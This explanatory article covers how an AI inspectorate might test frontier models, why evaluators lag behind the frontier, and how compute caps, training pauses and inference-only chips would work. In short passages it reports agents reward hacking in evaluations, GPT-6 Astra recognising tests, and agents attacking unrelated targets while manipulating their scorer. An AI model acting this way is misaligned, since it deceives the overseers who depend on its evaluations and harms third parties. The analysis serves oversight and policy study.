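# Compute caps, training pauses and whether AI inspectors could keep up

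## What would an AI inspectorate do, and how far behind are evaluators today?

An AI inspectorate is a body that tests AI models on behalf of states that have agreed on limits or safety rules for them. The idea comes from nuclear arms control. Inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency visit reactors and enrichment plants and account for the uranium there, and governments that distrust one another can rely on their findings. An AI inspectorate would do the same for frontier models, the most capable in existence at a given time, whether or not a company has released them. Its staff would obtain a model, find out what it can do, compare the result with limits the member states had set, and report to them. Governments worry most about models that can break into computer networks or help a novice make a pathogen, and lately about models that can do AI research with little human direction.

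An AI inspectorate would have to set a model tasks to find out what it can do, whereas nuclear inspectors can weigh uranium. The tasks have to be hard enough, because if a model solves all of them, inspectors can't tell how much more it could do. Meanwhile, companies keep making stronger models, so an inspectorate would trail the systems it inspects even if it gave most of the testing to AI agents (models that use tools and act over many steps). One proposed remedy is to slow AI development with a compute cap, which is a legal limit on the computing used in a training run or on the chips an actor may use, or with a training pause, which temporarily halts the training of more capable models. Whether either would help depends on how far behind inspectors are now and why.

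### The bodies that come nearest

No inspectorate with treaty powers appears to exist as of early December 2026, but four organisations do parts of the job. The UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body dating from 2023, tests frontier models by agreement with the companies that make them. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), in the US Department of Commerce, has much the same role. The EU AI Office, part of the European Commission, has firmer legal powers. The EU's AI Act entitles it to demand documents from makers of general-purpose models and to run its own evaluations. Because it has the treaty backing of twenty-seven states, it looks more like an inspectorate than the other three do. But it enforces the rules of only one market, and the United States and China, where the leading developers are based, have agreed on no limits that it could check.

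The fourth body, METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), is an American nonprofit with no legal powers, but its measurements are very influential. Fox, in *The METR Chart and Exponential AI Progress*, calls its best-known chart a key reference for the International AI Safety Report, a wide synthesis of the science on AI capabilities and risks. An episode of ChinaTalk, a technology-policy podcast, discussed METR's "monopoly on trust". METR gets access by invitation. According to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026), access for organisations like it remains a matter of company policy, and they have far less independence than regulators demand of bank examiners.

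Even with a treaty, inspectors would be short of tools. *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, by Fist, Khan and colleagues, recommends that the US government speed up work on verification technologies, which it lists as still needing development. These could let parties that distrust each other check compliance with an AI agreement.

### Where a model's ability comes from

A FLOP is one arithmetic operation on a chip, and the size of a training run is the total number of FLOPs it uses. In the first stage, pretraining, the model learns to predict what comes next in an enormous body of text and other data. The result is a base model. Post-training is further training of the base model. It includes fine-tuning on selected examples and reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and the training strengthens whatever earned a good score. Inference is running the model when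 people use it. Inference doesn't change the weights, the millions or billions of numbers set during training, but a user can still get better answers by using more computing on each question, for instance for longer reasoning or many attempts.

Raw FLOP understate how much training a company gets for its money, because methods and data improve. If a company finds a way to reach the same capability with a third of the computing, then 10^26 FLOP this year buy what 3 × 10^26 would have bought last year. People in the field call the improvement algorithmic progress, and they call the product effective compute:

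effective compute = training FLOP × efficiency gained through algorithmic progress

Luisa Rodriguez, who hosts a podcast for the careers charity 80,000 Hours, compares a limit on computing to a limit on fuel, which works until engineers build a more efficient engine that lets the car go faster on the same tank.

A frontier model can therefore improve in four ways: more training compute, better algorithms, more post-training, and more compute at run time. Fist and colleagues list similar drivers (better data, better training algorithms, more reinforcement learning, and bigger models). They add that outsiders poorly understand how each driver produces new abilities, because much of the best information stays inside the companies.

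OpenAI has offered one measure for the early part of this chain. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, writing as thezvi in *AI #197*, reports that the company published the perplexity of its base models over time and suggested using it to help track progress. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text, so it can be calculated without exam questions. Because it is measured on the base model, it would not reflect gains from post-training or run-time computing.

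### Capability lag

Capability lag is the time between a capability first existing at the frontier and inspectors being able to measure it reliably. For example, if a model can first carry out a forty-hour network intrusion in March, but nobody can reliably test for intrusions of that length until December, the lag is nine months.

A simple model helps in thinking about whether the lag shrinks. Let F be the level of the frontier and M the highest level that inspectors can measure reliably. F rises through the four channels. M rises at its own rate, as inspectors write harder tests, hire people, gain access and acquire better tools. If F gains f each month and M gains m, the gap between them changes by f − m each month. It closes only if M rises faster than F, and in that case closing it takes

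(F − M) / (m − f) months.

The time inspectors need to catch up depends heavily on how much the frontier slows. Suppose, for illustration, that they are 12 months of frontier progress behind and advance at half the frontier's old speed. If the frontier stops, they catch up in 24 months. If it slows to a quarter of its old speed, they need 48 months, and if it slows only to half, they never catch up. A limit that leaves some of the four channels open can fail this way, by slowing the frontier too little.

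The model treats capability as though it had a scale, but it has none. Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, argues that every available measure is of something related to capability, so a small step in a benchmark score may correspond to a large jump in what an AI system can do, or the reverse. Scores can still rank systems, since one that beats another on a test is probably better at whatever the test measures, though nobody can tell by how much. *General capability* is about claims of exponential progress and walls, but the point also applies to inspection, and it is why the lag is stated in months. The date when the frontier first did something and the date when inspectors could first test for it can both, at least in principle, be found. The rates f and m are less well founded, and are useful for reasoning about direction but not for precise estimates.

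The limited evidence on f suggests that it has risen. Four METR researchers spent eleven weeks at Anthropic in the late summer and autumn of 2026, with access to training data, computing figures, results from unreleased models, and staff. According to the summary of their report in Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast in October 2026 as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. On a benchmark index that Anthropic uses, the factor was 1.9. METR was confident that faster growth in computing did not explain the speed-up. It attributed roughly 80% of the speed-up to the use of AI in Anthropic's own research, though this estimate was very uncertain.

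The figure is uncertain. The index covers tasks that are easy to check, the earlier period may have been unusually slow, and Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR considered most useful, so readers have to take METR's judgement on trust. If f has doubled, an inspectorate that kept pace with the frontier until October 2025 and has improved at the same rate since would fall another half a month behind every month.

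### METR's ceiling

METR's chart plots the time horizons of AI models. A model's time horizon is the length of task it can complete at a stated success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. Ziegler, Barnes, Chan and their colleagues at METR introduced the measure in March 2025. They timed people with relevant expertise on a set of mostly software tasks, then gave the same tasks to AI agents. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, then one of the best models, succeeded half the time on tasks that take a person about 50 minutes. The time horizon at that success rate had doubled about every seven months since 2019, and possibly faster from 2024.

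The procedure runs as follows. METR pays skilled professionals to attempt each task and takes the geometric mean of the successful times as the task's length t. It gives the AI model a harness, the software that supplies tools and manages the interaction, and tunes this on a small set of practice tasks. Then it launches six independent runs on each task in a separate, larger set. Finally it fits a logistic curve to the results, which one can write as

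P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b)

where b sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer, and h is the 50% time horizon: when t equals h, the formula gives one half.

To locate h, the fit needs tasks both shorter and longer than h, including a fair number that the model usually fails. Only five of the 228 tasks in METR's suite are 16 hours or longer. A model whose true horizon is that long solves nearly all the others, so the curve's position depends on a handful of tasks, and one broken task or lucky run can shift it a lot. Beyond the longest task, the estimate mostly reflects the assumed shape of the curve. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* has carried a notice since 8 May 2026 that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with the current suite. METR posted the notice the day it added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model, to the chart.

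The assumed relationship between task length and difficulty also has problems for shorter tasks. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, re-analysed the 228 tasks and 26 AI systems without assuming that difficulty for an AI rises linearly with the logarithm of human time. He found that it hardly rises between 2 and 30 minutes and rises almost linearly elsewhere. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. Lewis's complaint about missing scales thus applies even to time horizons, the best scale the field has.

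Cheating makes the measurements even harder to interpret. Agents sometimes collect the points without doing the work, which researchers call reward hacking, and METR's staff have to look for such runs and decide how to score them. That decision can change the result a lot. For GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model from mid-2026, METR got three different figures, depending on how it scored the cheating.

METR published an update on 20 November 2026. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which relays a report in MIT Technology Review, METR added tasks estimated to take people far longer than those in the old suite, as well as more open-ended ones, so M did rise. Yet Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) say in the full title of *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that these capabilities "are getting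 harder to measure".

Evaluators could not place the strongest models on the public chart for about six and a half months, from the notice in May to the update in November. If horizons doubled every four months, the pace that Newsroom America gives, they roughly tripled in that time. Evaluators therefore appear to lag by at least half a year on long software tasks. The lag could be much longer, because the new long tasks rely at least partly on estimates of human time and because the frontier includes models that no outsider has seen.

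### Tests that run out

METR is unusual in stating the limit of what its test can measure. Other tests saturate, meaning that models score too close to the maximum for the test to measure further progress. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, built FrontierMath Tier 4 from mathematics problems hard enough to occupy specialists, and it was saturated about 14 months after launch.

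A case from the autumn of 2026 went faster still. Models often write out their reasoning before they answer, and safety staff read these logs for signs of trouble, so it matters how much a model can do without writing anything down. The Think Fast test suite measures this as a time horizon without written reasoning. A forecast based on its data up to April 2026 had the horizon passing 7 minutes by 2028 and reaching about 30 minutes by the end of the decade. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra’s no-CoT Time Horizon* then applied the suite to GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI had begun to roll out in September, and put its horizon somewhere between 8 minutes and an hour, probably 15 to 40 minutes. That is in line with a UK AISI estimate of 30 minutes on mathematics alone, and it means the forecast for 2030 had more or less come true in 2026. The estimate is also imprecise. Astra scored 98% or better on 10 of the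 suite's 37 benchmarks, up from 4 for GPT-5.5, and *Estimating GPT-6 Astra’s no-CoT Time Horizon* acknowledges that the curve-fitting suits the data less well with so many tests near their maximum scores.

Greg Kamradt of the ARC Prize Foundation, which sets puzzles that people find easy and machines find hard, had a similar reaction. OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, quotes him calling the model the best his foundation has tested and "a meaningful step change in frontier-model performance". Praise in a vendor's advertisement deserves some discount, but jumps like this are a problem for test makers, who design each test suite to last for an expected amount of progress.

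All this may exaggerate what the models can do, because real work is messier than a test with an automatic answer key, and models score much lower on it. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that the company's agents, working alone on internal research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, succeeded 23% of the time in March and 46% in October. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tried six models on tasks from Epoch's office, including the two that lead Epoch's capability index, and none met the standard Epoch expects of an employee. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, concludes from similar data that the famous charts badly overstate current abilities and that the gap between the charts and reality is widening.

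Naam is probably right about office and research work, and if so F is lower there than the test scores suggest. This has little effect on M. The 16-hour mark in METR's suite and the two-to-four-hour tasks at OpenAI come from different models, tasks and ways of scoring, so they don't directly contradict each other. But they are far apart, and an inspector who can't tell which better describes a given model can't tell which side of a legal limit it falls on. Naam's objection is also weakest for hacking, the area that worries governments most. A break-in either works or it doesn't, so hacking is more like a test with an answer key than an office job, and the high scores there may be more accurate.

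### What makes inspectors late

Some of the delay arises because the frontier keeps moving. METR says a full evaluation takes at least one to two weeks of calendar time. The thousand or so runs should in theory finish in a day, but infrastructure breaks, tasks need repair, and several people have to review suspicious runs. New models arrive in the meantime. In early September 2026, METR's chart had gained no new model since May, and it listed Claude Opus 4.7, Grok 4.3 and GPT-5.5 as still without a figure. OpenAI alone moved from GPT-5.6 Sol to GPT-6 Astra and then GPT-6.2 Astra between the summer and December. Model progress also saturates tests, since a suite too easy to measure this year's models would still have worked on last year's. If a limit really held the frontier still, inspectors could finish the queue and write tests that stayed hard.

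The other causes would outlast a standstill, starting with shortages of money and staff. METR says limited capacity makes it skip some releases. OpenAI reports that a researcher at the 90th percentile of agent use ran through $23,000 of it a day in October, at list prices. At that rate, CAISI's $10 million, which came up in the same ChinaTalk episode as METR's position, would cover one researcher for about 435 days. An inspectorate that meant to test models mainly with AI agents would need a much larger budget.

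Agents also cannot yet take over the part of the job that requires the most ingenuity, designing new evaluations, so people still do it. In METR's November update, models attempted this task and METR's researchers found none of the resulting evaluations useful, according to Newsroom America. It adds, though, that newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 reach "borderline above the bar" on such tasks, up from "clearly below the bar" a year before.

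People also have to do the tasks, because a time horizon means nothing without human times to compare with. Longer tasks take more labour to time. Three attempts at a 16-hour task take 48 hours of expert labour, so a hundred such tasks would take 4,800 hours, about two and a half working years for one person, even if every attempt succeeded. For some tasks, METR already lacks reliable human times and uses experts' guesses or times from its own quality checks instead. A freeze would stop the required task length from growing, but evaluators would still have to collect the missing times.

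*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), a pseudonymous re-analysis on the forum LessWrong, estimates how much uncertainty in human completion times affects METR's results. A systematic error as large as the spread between individual people would move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, so a reading of 16 hours could mean 7 hours or 37. Counting failed human attempts, which METR's method leaves out, raises horizons by 28 to 47%. Doubling times moved by less than 10% in every variation. On this evidence, METR knows how fast the horizons of frontier models are growing much better than how long they are, which is a problem for an inspector because a legal threshold is set at a particular level. The doubling time could also be off if METR gave its harder tasks to stronger people. This has not been tested, and ErnestScribbler has asked METR for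 the data.

Laboratory work is slower than any of this. To learn whether a model helps a novice to grow a virus, an inspector has to recruit novices, give some of them the model and others only ordinary resources, supervise both groups, and wait for cultures to grow. Neither faster chips nor a pause in training shortens the wait, but with a pause the result would still apply to a current model when it came out.

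A good test result is weaker evidence when the model can tell a test from ordinary use. Rodriguez reports that testers found GPT-6 Astra could do this about half the time.

Access may matter more than anything else on this list, because an evaluator who sees only public releases is measuring capabilities that the companies have already surpassed, however good the tests are. METR (2026) reports that its pre-release test of Claude Opus 5.5 involved ten business days of access through Anthropic's programming interface and covered five capability tasks. One was a budget version of a contest in training a small language model quickly, and another asked for judgements about conceptual arguments. METR worked without pay, and Anthropic could review and edit the text before METR signed it off. By contrast, METR's researchers spent eleven weeks inside the same company. Anthropic's technical report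 on Haiku 5.5, a smaller model, had put the acceleration of the company's research at 1.7 times. METR later put it at 1.9. Infobae explains that this figure was higher because it included new models that Anthropic had not yet released. thezvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (the initials stand for recursive self-improvement), quotes the forecaster Peter Wildeford, who says that the companies hold internal models more powerful than those the public can use, and that the acceleration becomes visible only when those models are counted.

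The companies have begun to give outside evaluators slightly more access. Anthropic has said that it will give six METR staff access much like an employee's, according to Mother Jones, and thezvi describes OpenAI as allowing at least some form of embedded evaluator. Both are promises that the companies can withdraw. In the United States, Fist and colleagues point to the FRONTIER Act, a federal bill from July 2026, which would require developers to send the Department of Commerce confidential summaries of the catastrophic risks from their internal use of frontier models, and to report critical safety incidents within 72 hours. Under the bill, the government would learn more about unreleased models than it does now, but the developers would write the reports themselves.

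## What would a cap or a pause stop, and what would it leave alone?

Inspectors would learn more with better access, but that would not slow AI development. Several groups have designed limits that might. Depending on the design, they would restrict the size of a training run, the share of a company's computing that may go into research, the age of the AI models that help with that research, or the kind of chip that factories may produce. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025) treats control over training, inference and algorithmic progress as separate capacities that governments may need. Most of the designs rely mainly on control over training, so they leave other ways of building a better model at least partly open.

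### MIRI's draft treaty

The most detailed design comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American nonprofit that expects superhuman AI built with today's methods to end in catastrophe. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) describes a coalition led by the United States and China that would forbid any training run above 10^24 FLOP. Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP would need approval and monitoring, and smaller runs would be unrestricted. MIRI's *Summary* of the treaty gives a separate limit of 10^23 FLOP for post-training.

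For a run in the monitored band, the developer would give the coalition's technical body its code, its data and an estimate of the FLOP the run would use. American and Chinese inspectors on site would both have to approve the run. During training, the body could ask for data on the partly trained model and halt the run if the results were alarming. Scher and colleagues add that these runs could use only approved methods, such as those on a whitelist. Inspectors would treat any new technique in a run as evidence of forbidden research.

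Rules on chips back up the ceilings. Any cluster more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100s, a common AI chip, would have to be housed in a monitored facility. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. Each performs roughly 10^15 operations a second at best, so a cluster just small enough to escape monitoring would need about a week of running continuously to reach 10^22 FLOP and nearly two years to reach 10^24. A small laboratory could therefore cross the reporting threshold unnoticed but would struggle to reach the banned level. A group that could train one model across many small clusters would get there more easily, so the draft restricts research into distributed training.

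Scher and colleagues chose low thresholds because nobody knows how large a run must be to produce a dangerous model, and they think a ceiling set too high would do far more harm than one set too low. They also expect methods to improve, so a 10^24 model trained when the treaty took effect would be better, perhaps much better, than one from 2025.

The ceilings apply only to new training. By MIRI's count, about 30 models had used more than 10^25 FLOP by 2025, starting with GPT-4, and people could keep using them. DeepSeek-R1 and gpt-oss-120B, at roughly 4 × 10^24 and 5 × 10^24 FLOP, exceed the training ceiling, so nobody could train a successor of the same size. Owners could still adjust the models they have. If the post-training ceiling applies separately from the compute already spent, as its separate number implies, a company could further train a 10^25 FLOP model using up to 1% of the compute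 of the original run. Inspectors would monitor that training once it passed 10^22 FLOP.

The draft would leave most methods that don't change a model's weights unrestricted. It would restrict research into "methods for training general-purpose AI systems" that greatly raise capability or cut the computing required. Writing a better prompt or harness involves no training, so that wording doesn't cover it. The draft also covers, more broadly, research into algorithms that advance general capabilities towards superintelligence, and a strict regulator might stretch this to include a very good harness. Restrictions on prompts would be hopeless to enforce, though, because anyone who can use a model can write a prompt.

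### Where the ceiling sits

MIRI's proposed cap is at the low end. Other advocates have suggested 10^25 or 10^27 FLOP, so the proposals span a factor of a thousand. Their effects depend on the size of the largest current runs, and there is little public data on that. In Nautilus' *There is Still Time to Stall the AI Apocalypse*, the Berkeley statistician William Fithian estimates that OpenAI trained GPT-6 Astra on more than 100,000 chips for four to six months. If 100,000 chips each did 10^15 useful operations a second for five months, the total would be about 1.3 × 10^27 FLOP. This could easily be wrong by a factor of several, because newer chips are faster than an H100, all chips sit idle for part of a run, and Fithian's figures are themselves a guess. But it suggests that 10^27 is near the frontier, 10^25 is around a hundred times below it, and MIRI's cap is around a thousand times below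 it.

A cap above the frontier slows nothing at first. If the largest runs use R FLOP and grow by a factor g each year, a cap at C starts to bind after

log(C/R) / log(g) years.

If a cap were set at ten times the compute of today's largest training run, and the largest runs kept growing fourfold a year, companies would carry on as before for about 20 months. The cap would not reduce inspectors' workload during that time, but they could use those months to set up.

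A cap at the frontier would stop training runs from growing. Companies could still train as many models of the permitted size as they liked, each with better data and methods, so effective compute would keep rising. In the simple model of the lag, f would fall but stay above zero.

Under a cap well below the frontier, new models would be trained with far less compute than existing ones, so for some years the strongest models would probably be ones that already existed. Until better methods let small runs overtake them, the frontier could advance only if their owners gave them more post-training or more computing at run time. This is the best case for an inspectorate, because few new models would join the list of those it most needs to understand. The companies that owned the existing models would also benefit, because no newcomer could legally match them.

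*AI breakout time*, a post on the forum LessWrong, gives a different reason to set the limit low. Existing models already help researchers build their successors, and each new model helps more, so progress should speed up as AI approaches dangerous capability. The post concludes that the higher governments set the limit, the less time they have to react when someone breaks it. The argument depends on AI speeding up AI research, which METR found had probably happened at Anthropic.

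A compute cap, however low, does nothing about models that people have already trained. Scher and colleagues accept this because they want the treaty in force before anyone trains a dangerous model. Once a model could cause a catastrophe merely by running, they write, governments would have to control inference as well. *The Closing Window* (2026) proposes a similar plan, which also assumes that the agreement would come before any dangerous model. If that assumption were wrong, according to the paper, inspectors would have to detect forbidden workloads or check that chips ran only approved models, even on small clusters.

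The premise looks weaker now than it did in 2025. NDTV Profit's *A 90-Day Wait Before AI Can Build Better AI?* describes an episode involving OpenAI and the AI company Hugging Face, in which a group of AI agents reportedly launched cyber activity against unrelated targets and tried to manipulate the system scoring them. The agents did little tangible damage, but a cap on new training would not have switched them off.

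### Dividing up a company's computing

A regulator could also control what companies do with their chips, regardless of the size of their runs. *How to pace the US frontier* (August 2026), by the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development, proposes several ways American regulators could do this.

The quickest option is a stopgap in which companies would use all their computing to serve outside customers and leave any spare capacity idle. With no chips for training, their unreleased models would stop improving too, which a ban on releases would not achieve. The AI Futures Project notes that companies could still generate training data in advance and save it until the pause ended, and that human engineers could go on making models cheaper to run. Cheaper models matter for inspectors because a customer who pays half as much for each step of reasoning can buy twice as many.

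A longer-lasting version replaces the 100% rule with floors. A company would have to spend at least 70% of its computing on outside customers and at least 25% on safety research that it published, leaving at most 5% for work on capabilities. Most projects mix safety and capabilities research, so regulators would find it very hard to tell the two apart, and auditors would check only that companies published their code and results. A company that used the 25% to improve its models would have to publish that work too, so it would pay the full cost and share the benefit with every competitor. The group would start the safety floor at about 5% and raise it as the rules settled, so that little would go wrong at first even if companies spent all of it on capabilities.

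Companies could cheat in less obvious ways. A company could sell computing power to an outside firm that used it to generate training data, then buy the data back. It could also train on logs of its customers' conversations. AI Futures would have companies agree to do neither, and would place auditors with employee-level access inside them to check.

Because the floors are percentages, they restrict a company less as its total computing grows. Suppose a company used to spend half its computing on research and training. A 5% allowance would cut that to a tenth, but if the company's total computing then triples every year, the allowance reaches the old amount in about two years. Capability also seems to rise with the logarithm of computing, so even at the start the loss is smaller than the percentages suggest. A floor therefore delays frontier progress and then lets it resume, unless regulators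 keep raising the floor or also limit new chips. The AI Futures Project worries that a constant share adds most of its extra time at low levels of capability, when the time is least valuable. It wants regulators to measure capabilities and adjust the shares accordingly.

Its alternative to the floors is a rule that AI research may use only models that finished training at least nine months earlier. Every training run would stay legal, but each generation of models would take longer to help build the next. In the group's modelling, the rule allows faster progress than the floors at lower capability levels and slower progress at higher ones. It would also reverse today's order, since people outside the company would usually get a model before the company's own researchers could use it for AI research. For inspectors, nine months is longer than the half-year by which evaluators seem to trail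 on long software tasks, though that half-year was a minimum and the actual lag could be longer. Auditors would have to look at what a model was doing and judge whether it counted as AI research, which the group thinks they could learn to do with practice.

In principle, AI Futures would most like to cap risk directly instead of using these proxies. Independent assessors with employee-level access would estimate each company's chance of causing an existential catastrophe, and the government might require it to stay below 1% a month. The figure comes from an example in which regulation cuts the risk of an irreversible AI takeover from 75% to about 40%. Three companies each running a 1% monthly risk would reach a combined 40% after about 17 months. The group points out that American aviation rules allow only a one-in-a-billion chance of catastrophic failure per flight-hour, so the example accepts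 a very large risk by comparison.

A risk ceiling would also be the hardest limit for inspectors to check. An auditor can count chips, or look up the date a model finished training, without knowing what the model can do. To estimate the monthly chance of a takeover, assessors would need the measurements that METR and others have trouble making. If they fell behind the frontier, the limit would become unreliable, and companies would press them to lower their estimates.

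### Chips that cannot train

In early October 2026, more than two dozen researchers from Berkeley, Stanford, Oxford and other institutions published a working paper on a "hardwired pause". Three of them, Eichengreen, Fithian and Holliday, summarised it for newspapers in *Cómo podría funcionar una pausa en el desarrollo de la IA*, which also ran in English in Mint. They argue that a worldwide pause on frontier training is feasible and could last a decade or more, depending partly on how fast training becomes more efficient.

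Governments would first halt production of chips that can train frontier models, the kind Nvidia sells to large data centres, and factories would make inference-only chips instead. Wesley Holliday, the philosopher among the three, told Nautilus that these chips would restrict certain operations that training needs, so even a large number of them would be of no practical use for it. Some could have the architecture and weights of one approved model built into the circuit. Owners would retire their old chips as inference-only ones became available. Until the old chips were gone, governments would have to find and register the great majority of them and verify that nobody trained on them.

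Such specialised chips already exist, but few buyers want a chip that can run only one model when a better one will come out within months. A pause would remove that objection. Companies would also have a product to sell throughout the pause, which the authors present as a main attraction of the plan.

The case for enforcement rests on the scale of AI training and chipmaking. Fithian says that training at Astra's size ties up so many chips for so long that a company could hardly disguise it as something else. He also says that all of China has less AI hardware than OpenAI. New chips depend on very few suppliers. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) lists one maker of extreme ultraviolet lithography machines (ASML), three makers of high-bandwidth memory and one dominant chip manufacturer (TSMC), and concludes that governments could halt production entirely if they had to. It also argues that nobody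 can currently build a secret factory for frontier chips, because such a factory is too large and complex.

All of this applies to training runs larger than today's frontier. Eichengreen and colleagues concede that an evader who trained a small model on a single computer might be impossible to detect, and evaders will need fewer chips as methods improve. The plan also depends on a nearly complete census of the old chips. They add that the owners of approved models could become "privileged monopolists" unless regulators intervened, a problem that a low FLOP ceiling also creates.

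Under the hardwired pause, unlike under a FLOP ceiling, inspectors would know which model a chip is running, because it can run only one, and nobody could fine-tune weights that are part of the circuit. The owner could still change the prompts and the harness, buy more chips, and let the model think for longer. These changes would get easier during the pause, because the proposal is meant to make inference fast and cheap.

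### Which channels each design reaches

The table shows how each design would affect the ways models improve. "Limited" means the design would slow an activity or stop only part of it.

| Design | Large pretraining | Smaller runs | Post-training | Run-time computing | Research |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIRI's draft treaty | Stopped above 10^24 FLOP | Limited from 10^22 to 10^24, untouched below | Stopped above 10^23 FLOP, limited from 10^22 | Untouched | Limited |
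| A cap at the frontier with no other rules | Stopped above the cap | Untouched | Untouched | Untouched | Untouched |
| AI Futures Project: all computing to customers | Stopped | Stopped | Stopped | Untouched | Limited |
| AI Futures Project: floors of 70% and 25% | Limited | Limited | Limited | Untouched | Limited |
| AI Futures Project: only models nine months old in AI research | Untouched | Untouched | Untouched | Untouched | Limited |
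| Hardwired pause (Eichengreen and colleagues) | Stopped | Limited | Limited | Untouched | Limited |

No design limits inference, the computing used to run trained models, at least for paying customers. The designers have commercial reasons for this, since inference brings in the revenue that makes a limit bearable. When AI company leaders called for a slowdown in September 2026, analysts told the Los Angeles Times (*Talk of AI pause slams Nvidia, AMD and Intel*, 2026) that current models could still serve customers during a pause in new development. One of them, Joel Brookhart of SemiAnalysis, expected no material slowdown in growth.

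For someone trying to measure the frontier, the largest gap in a training cap is that it doesn't limit computing at run time. *Beyond Training* (2026) counts heavy run-time computing as a separate loophole from better algorithms because it requires no extra training. A developer could take a model trained below 10^25 FLOP and get frontier-level results from it through repeated sampling, longer reasoning or a better harness. How far this can go is an empirical question, and the answer probably varies a lot by task. An inspector who certified a model under one run-time budget could not assume that the certificate held at a hundred times that budget.

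The research column is also weak because ideas leave less of a trace than chips do. MIRI's restrictions would rely on interviews with researchers, whistleblowers and intelligence work, and the hardwired pause would mainly deprive experimenters of hardware. *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are*, published by AI Frontiers, proposes a blunter method called Whole-Lab Inspection. American and Chinese inspectors would work inside the companies, with read-only access to messages, work logs, code and records of computing use. Governments could then police limits on post-training and on AI systems that do research by themselves, neither of which can be detected reliably by counting chips. But each country would have to let its rival's inspectors read its leading companies' files. AI Frontiers treats political will as the only thing missing, which may be right, but a great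 deal of it would be needed.

### Who supports which limit

The best-known advocate of slowing down, Anthropic chief executive Dario Amodei, opposes a pause. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), he wrote in September that AI companies, including his own, must improve their models more slowly so that work on risk can keep up. According to NDTV Profit's summary, he proposed that companies host embedded outside evaluators, that companies in democracies coordinate on safety standards with some relief from antitrust law, and that governments seek a wider deal that included China and dealt with secret cheating. He suggested checkpoints instead of an open-ended halt. A model that reached a certain capability would need evidence of specific safety properties before its developer could take it further or release it.

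Amodei's second essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), set out principles for legislation in November. According to La Nación's *Dario Amodei, de Anthropic, vuelve a proponer frenar el ritmo*, regulators could block the training or deployment of models above set capability thresholds if the safeguards were inadequate. The law would also require a wait of 60 to 90 days before a model could build its own successor without human involvement. Anthropic also acted on its own, delaying the pretraining of its next frontier model by at least six weeks, from November to January, and introducing a trial 14-day hold before it uses a newly trained model for research on the next one. That hold is roughly as long as METR needs for one full evaluation if there are no major problems, and about a twentieth of the nine months that AI Futures proposes.

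Amodei still calls a pause "both infeasible and undesirable". He argues that authoritarian states might build powerful AI first, that the technology has benefits, and that companies can build it safely. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, quotes the passage and disagrees with nearly all of it. Lifland, who writes for the AI Futures Project, thinks that getting to very low risk would take many years of slowdown, far longer than America's lead over China, and so would likely require an international deal. He would pause AI research and development as soon as possible and use the pause to show Beijing that Washington was serious. He would let development resume only if talks failed, and then as slowly as competition with China allowed. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, complains that Amodei asserts that AI will turn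 out well if everyone does their job, without arguing for it. The complaint is fair to the quoted passage, which contains much of the case against a pause.

Others doubt the motives behind calls for limits, or the danger itself. Gil Luria, an analyst at D.A. Davidson, told the Los Angeles Times that Anthropic and OpenAI had grown large enough to shape regulation and use it to prevent competition. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, called the doomsday scenarios totally unfounded. Neither Luria's suspicion nor Huang's dismissal settles much, because Nvidia would lose most from a halt in the production of training chips, while Anthropic and OpenAI would gain from a ceiling that froze the market.

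The American and Chinese governments have both refused to slow AI through regulation, Nautilus reports. President Trump dismissed the risks in September, according to the Los Angeles Times. He said that American law already bans dangerous technologies and punishes companies for the damage their products do, and that the country has to keep improving its AI to stay ahead of China. Scher and colleagues had judged in 2025 that neither government worried enough about superintelligence to agree to a halt. Eichengreen and colleagues describe the obstacle as a mutual fear of falling behind. They respond that the two countries would be in a repeated game, where a country caught cheating by monitors would lose more from the deal's collapse than it had gained. They add that the history of nuclear weapons makes an agreement worth trying. MIRI's draft would also require a state to give 12 months' notice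 before leaving, so the other side would have some warning.

If no deal comes, the United States could hold back alone for about six months before the nearest Chinese company caught up, according to Scher and colleagues. AI Futures estimates about a year, since Chinese companies learn from American models and would have less to copy. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* puts China six to seven months behind, and estimates that the gap would be 13 to 14 months if China had no American models to learn from. That gap isn't quite the same as the time China would need to catch up if American progress stopped. ChinaTalk also argues that limits on computing would shrink America's lead less than people expect, because each step up in capability takes several times more computing than the last.

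*Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) is more pessimistic about a leader acting alone. It models the race as a game between a leader and a follower and tests two rules similar to AI Futures': a monthly ceiling on risk and a delay before models may help with research. When the follower keeps racing, both rules lower the leader's chance of causing a catastrophe but raise the world's overall chance of one. The result depends on the model's assumed payoffs and speeds, and it has little bearing on a follower that slows because it has less to copy, which is what ChinaTalk and AI Futures expect. Even on their view, a national limit gains about a year, half the 24 months that inspectors needed in the earlier illustration with a frontier that stood still.

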